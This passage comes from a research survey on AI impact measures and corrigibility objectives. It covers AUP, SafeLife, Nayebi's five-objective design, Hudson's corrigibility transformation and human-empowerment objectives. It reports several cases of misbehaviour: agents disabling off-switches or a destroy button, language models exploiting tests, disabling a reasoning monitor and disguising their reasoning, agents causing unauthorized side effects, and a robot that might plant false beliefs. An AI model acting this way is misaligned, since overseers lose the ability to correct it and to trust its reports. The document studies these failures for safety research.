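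Kulveit's standard may be too strict, however. He suggested quantum field theory as a benchmark for a description free of human influence. One reply was that researchers avoid human models to prevent particular hazards, and that independence from humans has no value in itself. This seems right, because a list of objects such as crates and vases gives an agent little information that would help it manipulate anyone, and a sign error can't turn the list into the opposite of human preferences.

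But such descriptions are easy to get wrong. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, note that methods such as AUP require a world model that already contains the relevant people, options and consequences. They asked five language models to turn written scenarios into formal models with players, states and actions. For nine simple games, 134 of the 135 results passed a strict check that they worked, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. Claude Opus 5 expanded one compact game to 101 states, partly by inventing bids that the instructions had ruled out. In 11 more open-ended scenarios, the results averaged only 30% to 77% of the required number of players, depending on the scenario. If the overseer is missing, the penalty can't reflect anything the overseer would do.

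Cultural assumptions can enter in the same way. When Djaffal and colleagues changed only the country label in one workplace scenario, Llama 3.3 produced a world with 8 states for "India" and a chain of 16 states for "USA (Native American)". The researchers have not yet established whether such differences are unjustified, and they did not measure the effect on an agent's plans. But any penalty based on reachable states would use a different set of states in each case.

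Language-model agents that use software tools often get a much cruder description. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) discusses the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between AI models and tools, which lets a tool's provider label it as "read-only" or "destructive". The standard treats these labels as advisory. Somebody has to decide which changes count as destructive before the agent starts work, and a safeguard that relies on the label depends on that judgement.

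### Butterfly effects

Actions also have large effects that nobody can predict. In Krakovna's example, taking a different route to work may change which people are born. If an impact measure counted all such effects, no action would have a low impact. People avoid this problem by counting only effects that are easy to predict and for which they hold someone responsible. They would hold Krakovna responsible if she walked into a busy street and a car hit her, but not if a brick fell on her from a building.

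AUP can handle effects the agent can't predict, because attainable utilities are averages over possible futures. Suppose moving a box affects which storms form next month, but the agent can't tell how. It expects a 5% chance that a storm will cut off its power whether or not it moves the box, so the storm adds nothing to the penalty. If it had a weather model good enough to trace the storm to the box, its estimate would depend on whether it moved the box, and moving it could incur a large penalty. So the impact of the same action can differ between agents, depending on how well they predict its effects.

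A designer could tell the agent to ignore butterfly effects, but Krakovna warns that it might then cause them on purpose. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, agreed and cited a test case called Chaotic Hurricanes. He would prefer to look inside a system to detect when it is deliberately optimizing a part of the world that people don't want it to care about. He thinks this might require several philosophical advances. Someone would also have to specify which parts of the world the system shouldn't care about. Krakovna suggested limiting how well the agent can model the effects of its actions, but this would also make it less useful.

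The survival goal doesn't solve this problem. An agent able to steer storms could direct one at a distant city without penalty if this didn't change its own chance of staying on.

### Choosing goals that matter to people

Krakovna thinks an impact measure can include some human values, as long as it is easier to design than a system that learns human values in general. She suggested that designers could choose auxiliary goals that reward a broad sample of things people care about, and rely on those goals to protect the rest.

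Armstrong argues in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* that designers can't avoid some choice of this kind. He imagines scientists who have built a "low-impact" AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, red or blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the scientists can't remember which. Under a utility function that assigns an enormous loss to a yellow light in that room during that hour, the war would be the low-impact option. An AI that had a low impact on all possible utility functions would have to respect even this stupid one, so somebody has to define which functions count.

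AUP partly avoids this problem because it adds up changes over a sample of goals and doesn't require a low impact on each one. The random goals in the gridworlds also have the same range of rewards, so none can outweigh all the others. Suppose that turning on the yellow light lowers the attainable utility of one of 30 goals from 1 to 0, while a war lowers that of the other 29 from 1 to 0.5. PENALTY is then 1 for the light and 14.5 for the war. But this example assumes that the war damages the agent's own abilities and that the goals are not mostly about air molecules.

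A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that researchers often get good results on problems that are unsolvable in general, and that an AI with sensible concepts would probably not treat the yellow-light function as reasonable. Armstrong replied that this was his point, since designers need some definition of "reasonable". He accepts that defining it is easier than specifying human values in full, because people with very different moral views would agree that a low-impact agent shouldn't needlessly smash vases and needn't worry about convection currents. But he still expects the definition to be much harder than the rest of the problem.

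In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to get this information without asking anyone. People usually arrange their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase sits unbroken in a room that someone uses every day, that person has probably taken care not to break it.

Their algorithm assumes that a person called Alice acted in the room for some time before the robot started. It describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and looks for the weights $\theta$ on those features that best explain the state $s_0$ in which the robot finds the room:

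$$\theta^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{\theta}\,\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)$$

The algorithm assumes that Alice usually, but not always, chooses the better action. If one action is worth 2 more than another, she is about 7.4 times as likely to choose it. Suppose half of the convenient routes across the room would break the vase, and Alice has crossed ten times. The vase would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of still being whole if she didn't care about it, and a chance close to 1 if she did, so an intact vase suggests that she cares. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's inferred reward and the reward for its own task.

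Shah and colleagues compared this with several alternatives, including a version of relative reachability:

| What the robot should do | Relative reachability | Preferences inferred from the starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase that Alice has walked around | Pass | Pass |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Pass | Pass |
| Harvest apples without an instruction, as Alice did | Fail | Pass |
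| Use up a battery to keep a train running, without an instruction | Fail | Pass |
| Avoid a vase that was never near Alice's route | Pass | Fail |

In the battery test, relative reachability discouraged the robot from using up a battery. The inference method inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, because one battery was gone and the train was still running. In the last test, the robot using the inference method broke the vase because Alice's route provided no evidence about it. When the algorithm was run without Alice's starting point, it had to include every possible one. Some of the resulting routes went past the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

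Krakovna describes this method as effectively learning an impact measure with no human input. Nobody has to give the robot feedback, but the method includes a human model that makes assumptions about how rationally Alice acts and how long she has been acting. The experiments also relied on hand-written features and full knowledge of how each room works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the approach to simulated robots, inferring what a user must have done by simulating backwards from the observed state. The results were fairly good, but the paper concludes that such information can't completely replace supervision of the reward.

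None of the rooms contained an off-switch, but the last row of the table suggests a difficulty. If Alice has never needed the switch, its still working doesn't show that she cares about it, as with the vase she never passed. If she tested the switch every week, her effort would be evidence that she does. Shah and colleagues give the similar example of oxygen. People want it in the atmosphere, but nothing they did put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer this preference.

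### A goal learned without human input

The best evidence that a penalty can work without this kind of information comes from SafeLife. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested AUP with a single auxiliary goal that nobody had chosen for its meaning.

SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earned reward for maintaining grey cells in marked areas in three of the four tasks, and for removing red cells in the other. The levels also contained green patterns that didn't affect the reward, but the researchers wanted the agent to leave them alone. The agent could disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past it.

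Training had three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used its observations to train an autoencoder, the network that compressed each view into one number for use as the auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learned Q-values for this auxiliary reward.
3. For 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task reward minus the AUP penalty, while the penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

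To measure side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of each episode with how they would have developed without the agent. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning method without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain grey cells, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
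| Maintain grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Maintain grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

The researchers tuned the settings only on the first task. They also tried a simpler penalty for any change from the starting state. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP on the second and third tasks, where little changed unless the agent acted, but it earned less reward. On the last task, where cells appeared at random, it usually wandered and earned nothing.

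These results are good evidence that a penalty can reduce side effects without containing human preferences, but they also show that the choice of goal still matters. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder's number with a random combination of values from the screen, the penalty removed 48% of side effects on the last task but had little effect on the others. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder gave the goal more structure. It may have picked up large visible differences between screens, such as those that appear when the agent disturbs green patterns.

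SafeLife also avoids much of the problem of describing states. Its designers had already divided the world into visible cells of a few kinds, so the autoencoder had no heat or air to encode. In a real building, the largest differences between camera images might come from sunlight and shadows, and a goal based on those differences might have little to do with what people want to protect.

The experiments did not test human control, so an agent that did very well in them could still prevent a shutdown. The researchers neither assumed nor modelled another agent, and the tasks had no overseer or off-switch. The penalty also used a one-step comparison without rollouts, as it did for the agent that disabled the switch in Correction. Distant consequences had little influence on the penalty because the discount factor in SafeLife was 0.97, which gives a reward 100 steps away about 5% of the weight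 of an immediate one.

### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper about Alice, doubts that any impact measure can be objective, safe and useful all at once, as its designers want. In his terms, an objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophic plan, and a useful one still lets the AI accomplish something worthwhile.

Suppose an AI could distribute a vaccine or release a virus, and a value-free measure gives both plans the same impact. Any limit the designers set on impact will then allow both plans or forbid both. To allow only the vaccine, the measure needs to include the information that people would rather be healthy.

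Shah also describes the problem in bits of information. Singling out one desired behaviour from 1,024 possibilities takes ten bits, because each bit halves the number that remain. A general preference for low impact supplies only a few bits about what people want. He worries that if a penalty based on only those few bits were strong enough to prevent every catastrophe, the AI would never do anything.

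When Shah first raised such doubts, Turner thought it was far too early to give up, because he had worked on the method for only two months, alone, and could still change the formula. Shah replied that his argument applied to all possible impact measures, not just to AUP. His argument is informal and depends on harmful and useful plans having similar impacts. Turner tries to avoid the problem by measuring the agent's power. If catastrophes require far more power than useful tasks do, a limit on power could separate the two without referring to values. Krakovna's example of an escaped virus directly challenges this, because an agent could cause a pandemic without gaining power.

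A recent theorem suggests that designers could give up capability instead. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concerns agents that maximize a proxy for the true reward function. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits about the true function, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe. But an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on the status quo even if the proxy contains few bits. The theorem supports Shah's view that a small amount of information about values is not enough to make a very capable agent both safe and useful, though it doesn't prove his claim about impact measures because it is about reward functions.

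Recent work on language-model agents often gives up objectivity. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the attainable utilities in AUP with scores from a group of evaluators. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a test that defines side effects by what the user has authorized. Across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models, agents caused unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. Unclear instructions made these side effects more likely, but the rate was still 8.4% on tasks that had clear instructions and other kinds of traps. A value-free measure couldn't define side effects this way, because deleting a file has the same effect on the computer whether or not the user asked for it.

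## How much of the principal must be represented to close the gap

AUP represents nothing about the principal, not even which switch is theirs. Several researchers have proposed objectives that represent more, from a description of the off-switch to a model of how people pursue their goals. Each addition fixes some of the failures in the warehouse. But richer descriptions of people bring back some of the risks that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid, and they don't always give the principal more control.

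### Only the control channel

The smallest addition is a description of the control channel, the button or message through which a correction reaches the agent. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds its design around this channel. In the basic game, an assistant and a human each see part of a situation, and the assistant can send messages. The assistant can then bypass the off-switch and act, turn itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or shut the assistant down.

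The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five objectives:

| Objective | What the assistant gains or loses | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or turning itself off | $\alpha_1=200$ |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the chance that a shutdown command would work, compared with doing nothing | $\alpha_2=150$ |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | $\alpha_3=101$ |
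| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary rewards, compared with doing nothing | $\alpha_4=100$ |
| Task | How useful the outcome is, from $-B$ to $B$ | $\alpha_5=1$ |

The example weights are for $B=1$. Apart from being in descending order, the weights have to satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

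where $c$ is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero, here 0.1. These gaps turn the sum into a strict ranking. A lie costs the assistant 202 points, for example, while the most it could gain from lying on the impact and task objectives together is 102.

Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant in this game waits for the human, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages, keeps its impact penalty at zero and does the task as well as it can within those limits. The proof assumes very little about the human, because the reward for waiting is the same whatever the human replies. The assistant therefore waits even for someone who often gives the wrong reply.

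Nayebi keeps the objectives separate because of another proof, which shows that no single reward function can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where an agent can turn itself off, overwrite its own reward with a larger one, or earn reward from a catastrophe. But the design seems to work because the safety terms refer to things that a task reward leaves out, and because the task reward can never outweigh them. The separation can't be what helps, since a weighted sum of the objectives is still a single number.

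In the warehouse, this solves the problem of the rarely needed switch. AUP's penalty for cutting the cable was only 0.007 when the overseer had a 1% chance of pressing the switch. Nayebi's switch-access term depends on whether a press would work, so cutting the cable loses the robot 150 points however likely a press is, and the robot takes the longer route.

The design also treats honest and dishonest persuasion differently. One of Nayebi's auxiliary rewards measures whether anyone who tried could still shut the robot down within a step. An overseer who has seen the smoking toaster still could, so showing it to them doesn't change this reward, and the robot can do so freely. If it lied about the smoke, it would lose 202 points. It could still mislead the overseer with true statements, for instance by mentioning the toaster but not its own overheated motor. Nayebi expects the low-impact term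 to block misleading truths that lead to irreversible outcomes, but it can do this only if the outcome affects one of the auxiliary rewards.

The corroded cable remains a problem. The switch-access term penalizes changes in both directions, so the robot loses 150 points for repairing a broken switch, the same as for breaking a working one. It loses nothing for staying silent about the fault, because silence doesn't count as lying. Nayebi intends the term to preserve access to shutdown, not to increase it. That is reasonable for preventing the assistant from seizing power, but it leaves out Soares and colleagues' requirement to repair or report faults. The game has only one human, so the design doesn't cover strangers, and someone still has to specify whose commands count.

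Even a description this small depends on what "doing nothing" means. An earlier version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* compared the result of the assistant's action with a world in which nothing changed, so the assistant could be penalized for changes that people made on their own. In the 2026 version's comparison, people and their surroundings carry on as they would have if the assistant had done nothing.

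Nayebi extends the guarantee to assistants that act repeatedly and create copies of themselves, which inherit the five objectives. But this theorem covers far fewer agents than one might expect. It requires each safety margin to be larger than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. The margin for the low-impact term is always below $\alpha_4$, while the conditions on the weights make $B_{\max}$ larger than $4.5\,\alpha_4$. Both can be true only if

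$$\frac{9\gamma}{1-\gamma}<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma<0.1$$

To an agent this short-sighted, a reward two steps away is worth less than 1% as much as an immediate one. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, used a discount factor of 0.996. So the theorem doesn't apply to agents that plan ahead, which have the strongest reasons to avoid shutdown.

An assistant that waits for approval before every action also creates a practical problem. It sends its overseer a constant stream of requests, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how such requests wear down people's attention.

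### Removing the reason to refuse

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also represents only the control channel, but it changes the agent's goal so that the agent gains nothing by blocking corrections.

The designers first let the agent refuse any update at no cost. Every action $a$ then comes in two versions, $a_0$, which refuses updates, and $a_1$, which accepts them. If $Q_G$ is the expected discounted reward under the original goal $G$, the agent's new reward is

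$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[i=1]$$

The first term is what the action would be worth if the agent refused updates, and the agent gets it whether or not it refuses. The second is a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting updates. The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so the agent tries to maximize only the reward for its current choice. It still plans ahead in effect, because $Q_G$ includes the long-term consequences under the old goal.

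For example, suppose a robot is five steps from a target worth 1, with $\gamma=0.9$. A tile on the direct route has a 50% chance of sending a shutdown request. The robot could first press a button that blocks such requests, which adds three steps. With $\delta=0.01$, the values are:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 0.30 | 0.60 |
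| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses. If the designers prohibited refusal, it would press the button. If they gave it a large reward for being shut down, it might wait near the tile until a request came. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown. Because the robot can refuse without penalty, every other way of blocking updates is a waste of effort, so designers don't have to list those ways in advance.

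Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until somebody sends an update, provided that the world responds the same way to both. In one gridworld test, the agent had to disable an unauthorized source of shutdown requests but accept requests from an authorized one. Agents with the transformation usually did this, while agents with ordinary training, extra rewards for updates or a built-in rule to accept updates almost never did. In a second test, the agent collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to its goal. Large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation, but agents with those rewards often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for supervision.

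Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. The averages were:

| | Goal of passing the tests | Same goal, and told they can disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
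| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The effect is large, but Hudson described the transformed goal in the prompt rather than training the models on it. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow such a goal when given it, not that training would reliably produce it. The top row also shows that accepting correction has limits, since the models cheated as often as before and only stopped trying to avoid the consequences.

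The transformation removes the motive for disabling a switch, but a robot can still disable one as an unintended side effect of its task. If driving over the cable saves the warehouse robot 0.02 of its task reward, that saving is part of $Q_G(s,a_0)$, so the transformed robot still drives over it. Hudson acknowledges this problem and suggests combining the method with work on conservative behaviour such as AUP. Nayebi's switch-access term would address it better than AUP.

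The transformed agent also defers to a channel rather than a person. It accepts an update from a thief who has gained access to the authorized channel, and Hudson warns that designers must take care over who may use it. Still, the agent can distinguish an authorized command from an unauthorized one, which AUP can't do.

### What the human can do

A principal also needs to do things other than send corrections. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase the human's empowerment, the influence that the human's actions have on future states. Amodei and colleagues had considered empowerment as something to limit in the agent. Here the agent tries to raise it in somebody else:

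$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the agent and the human, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight on the human's empowerment $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$. The agent needs to know which actions the human could take, but not what the human wants.

Du and colleagues first tested this in a gridworld where heavy blocks trapped a simulated human in the centre. An assistant that tried to infer the human's goal succeeded in every trial if it had two candidate goals and one was right. If it considered every square, or if the true goal was missing from a short list, it succeeded about half the time. It typically failed by putting a block on the human's goal square. The human then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence. The empowerment assistant freed the human every time,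 but the human took an average of 4.8 steps to reach the goal, compared with 2.6 when goal inference succeeded.

They then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing site, with a software copilot that could override their controls. Adding the empowerment bonus to the copilot's training raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. This is the more impressive result because it involved real people, but the bonus only roughly approximated empowerment, by measuring how much the lander's final position varied over ten random simulations. The human and the copilot controlled the same craft, so the bonus couldn't separate the human's influence from the copilot's. Players gave the empowerment copilot a higher average score for leaving them in control, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

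In the warehouse, representing the principal's actions fixes several failures. If those possible actions include pressing the switch, a working switch gives the principal 1 bit of influence over whether the robot runs. Cutting the cable or giving the switch to a stranger removes that bit, no matter how rarely the principal would use it. Repairing a corroded cable restores the bit, so the robot now has a reason to make the repair, which it lacked under both AUP and Nayebi's design.

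Empowerment has other failures. If the robot persuades an overseer never to press the off-switch, the overseer still could, so the switch still contributes its bit of empowerment. Like Turner's measure, empowerment also counts trivial options, so a few light switches could make up for the loss of the off-switch.

The approach also introduces a new risk. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which develops it further, notes that someone could easily reverse the sign of the objective to produce an agent that minimizes people's empowerment. A bug could do the same, as Kumar and Garrabrant feared. A sign error in AUP would also be dangerous, but the resulting agent would seek large changes in its own abilities rather than try to make people helpless.

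### Empowering the wrong person

The objective also has to specify whose empowerment counts. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to this kind of gridworld. The assistant served only the user. They generated 400 small layouts and measured how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than they would have had if the assistant had moved at random:

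| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximized the user's empowerment | Assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants sat on the square the bystander was trying to reach, or built a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant left the box there. This counts as disempowerment only because the assistant is compared with one that moves at random, which would presumably have freed the bystander sometimes. The assistant would have done no harm compared with a baseline of doing nothing.

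In the last row, an assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander got in the way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random. The result may therefore depend on a detail of how they estimated empowerment.

Human control is at risk when the user and the principal are different people. Suppose a warehouse worker uses a robot while an overseer holds the off-switch. Because the overseer can stop the robot at any moment, the worker's instructions have less influence on what happens. A robot that maximizes the worker's empowerment therefore has an incentive to disable the switch.

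Yang and colleagues tried an objective that adds the user's empowerment to the bystander's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. They weighted the two people equally and point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. In the warehouse there is a correct answer, because the overseer is entitled to stop the robot and the worker isn't, but the designers would have to give the robot that information.

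### What the human could achieve

Empowerment counts the effects people can have, including ones nobody would want. A more detailed objective represents goals people might pursue and how well they could achieve them. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) in effect applied AUP's idea to other people.

Their agent receives a bonus when it finishes its task and leaves the world in state $s'$:

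$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

Each $V$ is a value function, which gives the reward someone else could expect to collect from that state. $P(V)$ is the probability of that value function, and $\alpha_2$ is a "caring coefficient". Suppose the agent has used the only key to a factory. Returning it to its hook would take two steps, each of which reduces the agent's reward by 1. There is a 30% chance that the next worker needs the key, and they would lose 10 if they had to search for it. Returning the key therefore loses the agent 2 but spares the next worker an expected loss of 3, so with equal weights and no discounting the agent returns it. AUP might also preserve access to the key, but only the agent's own access.

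Alamdari and colleagues found an incentive that matters for shutdown. If other people can expect only negative rewards after the agent finishes its task, the agent can postpone that loss by never finishing. They prove that the agent won't do this if there is no discounting, every step gives it a negative reward and finishing is always possible. In their basic model, other people act only after the agent has finished, so nobody interrupts it and the method isn't tested on correction.

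Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, went further and made human power the agent's entire objective. They tested this objective in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from the rest of the grid. The agent did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

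A revised version, by Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the formula from a list of desired properties. A goal is any set of states that a person might want to reach. $C_h^g(s)$ is roughly the probability that person $h$ reaches goal $g$ from state $s$, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^2$$

Someone who can reach either of two goals with certainty has $\log_2 2=1$ bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, giving them a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals, has $\log_2(4\times 0.5^2)=0$ bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. Light switches would still count, but designers can reduce such distortions by choosing which goals to include.

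The robot needs a model of what people would do if they had each possible goal, including their mistakes, habits and expectations of others, but it doesn't need to know which goal they actually have. Heitzig and Potham rely on this model for several useful predictions. Their robot would offer people a shorter menu of options than one that merely maximized the number of options, because people choose badly from long menus. It would also make binding commitments, since people can use a robot better if they know how it will respond.

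The total over all people gives extra weight to those with the least power:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

With $\xi=1$, if two people start with 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's last bit. The sum starts at $0.5+0.5=1$ and always exceeds 1 once one person has 0 bits. This would deter some of the harm to bystanders that Yang and colleagues found. But large enough gains to two other people would outweigh the loss unless $\xi$ is at least about 1.58.

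In some cases, handing the switch to a stranger still carries no penalty. Heitzig and Potham require the total to stay the same if two people swap their levels of power, and giving the stranger the switch is such a swap if the stranger and the principal are otherwise alike. AUP had the same flaw. Fairness between people is a sensible aim for society, but a principal has a special claim to control a particular machine, and this objective deliberately ignores such claims.

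### Would the agent let people use their power?

Choosing usually means giving up other options, so an agent that maximizes human power might never let someone sign a ten-year lease. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this conflict between empowerment and goals that limit a person's other options. Du and colleagues saw a version of it in Lunar Lander. When they gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a landed craft can no longer go anywhere.

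Heitzig and Potham reply that, in their measure, a goal counts only to the extent that the person could reach it, given what the robot would do. A robot that never let anyone sign a lease would reduce the value of every goal that involves signing one. They predict that a robot guided by their measure would ask for confirmation before an irreversible step and then obey.

In one example, a person orders one of two actions and makes a mistake 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, the person's chance of getting what they wanted, discounted for delay, is about 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.964. Asking twice lowers it to 0.958 because of the extra delay, so the robot asks once.

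This answers the simplest form of the objection well, but the example makes two favorable assumptions. The robot is completely impatient, so it ignores the power that the person will lose after the action. It has also committed in advance to obeying a confirmed order. Without that commitment, a patient robot would face the same choice again when the confirmation arrived, and delaying once more would keep the person's options open a little longer. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to make such commitments whenever it can, but a real system may be unable to make them.

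Heitzig and Potham also apply the measure to a robot with a pause button and a button that destroys it. They find that the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed.

For example, suppose there is one person and the robot, under the simplest settings, minimizes the expected discounted sum of $2^{-I}$, where $I$ is the person's power at each step. The person has 5 bits of power with the robot's help and 3 bits without it, and a working button that destroys the robot adds 1 bit until the person presses it. With a discount factor of 0.99, disabling the button gives a total of about 3.1. Leaving it working gives about 2.5 if the chance of a press at each step is 0.1%, but 7.0 if the chance is 1%. The robot disables the button if the chance is above about 0.17%.

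The human-power robot respects the destroy button only if it expects people hardly ever to use it, whereas AUP protects rarely used switches least. The robot's decision also depends on its estimate of how much it helps. If that estimate is too high, it will keep running just when people have reason to get rid of it, much as Carey's agent ignored a shutdown command because its model of human wishes was wrong. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that training might produce world models that are convenient but wrong, especially about human behaviour.

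They also predict that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more, for example in a dilemma where people would cooperate only if they wrongly expected others to. They aren't sure that this would be bad, since the robot would do it only when it increases human power. But it would clearly be bad for a principal trying to stay in control, because the robot would be deciding what the principal believes.

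One response is to make corrigibility the agent's only goal, so that no other goal can compete with it. Max Harms, who has also written about corrigibility with Potham, favors this approach but calls his own attempt at a formula "faux". Such formulas can easily go wrong. Suppose the agent's score is the difference between how well things turn out when it follows the principal's real wishes and when it follows random ones. If the right setting on a machine is worth 10 to the principal and the wrong one is worth 0, the score is 10. Wiring a bomb to the wrong setting, making it worth −1,000, would raise the score to 1,010. The principal's wishes would matter far more, but only because the principal would be in much greater danger. Heitzig and Potham avoid this particular problem because their measure uses probabilities, which can't go below zero.

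### What the human would judge to be worth stopping

None of these objectives ensures that the principal will press the switch at the right time. Carey and Everitt cover this with two conditions, vigilance and caution, which both refer to what the human values. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the requirements for correction and still make people worse off on average. To show that the design benefits people, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown does no net harm. Hudson likewise relies on the original goal, before the transformation, to meet both conditions, so the designers need a goal that already gives the agent a reason to keep people informed and to remain safe to switch off.

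An agent could ensure vigilance without knowing anything about its principal's values if the principal had unlimited time, because the agent could tell them everything. But real overseers have limited time. Suppose a robot has a plan that will double both the noise in the warehouse and the electricity bill, and its overseer has time to read one line. One overseer would stop the plan because of the noise and another because of the bill, so each needs to read about a different effect. A rule for writing that line without regard to the overseer's values will fail one of them. An agent that must guarantee vigilance for busy people with different values therefore needs some information about those values.

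Caution also depends on how people weigh the effects of stopping an agent, because those weights determine whether stopping it does net harm. If shutting down the robot would spoil a delivery of meat but spare the neighbours a night of noise, the meat's owner and the neighbours will disagree about whether the robot is safe to switch off.

This rules out a complete value-free guarantee, but an approximate one may be good enough. Some facts matter to almost any principal, such as whether the switch works, what the agent is about to do and whether it has started other machines. Designers can require the agent to report those without modelling anyone's tastes. A list of common concerns, such as injuries, costs and legal trouble, would cover much of the rest. That list would contain human values, but far fewer than a model of everything the principal wants.

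How good an approximation must be depends on what is at stake. Nayebi derives a condition for the single-step game. If the agent is worth $g$ on average when it behaves safely, and a failure can cost at most $B$, people still benefit on average as long as the chance of failure is at most

$$\frac{g}{B+g}$$

With $g=0.2$ and $B=1$, the agent can fail once in six runs. For the user in the earlier example, who gains 5 from an agent but could lose 10,000, it can fail only about once in 2,000 runs.

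Learned objectives may struggle to meet even the easier limit. Nayebi also proves that the chance of failure is at most proportional to the errors in what the assistant has learned. With the example weights from the table, an error of one thousandth in each of the five objectives allows a failure rate of up to 32%. This worst-case bound is above one in six, though the true rate could be much lower. The large weights that put safety first also magnify any error in the safety objectives.

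An impact penalty could make approximate control more acceptable by limiting the damage from a failure, even if it didn't make failures less frequent. If the penalty reduced that user's largest possible loss from 10,000 to 50, they would still benefit on average from an agent that failed once in eleven runs.
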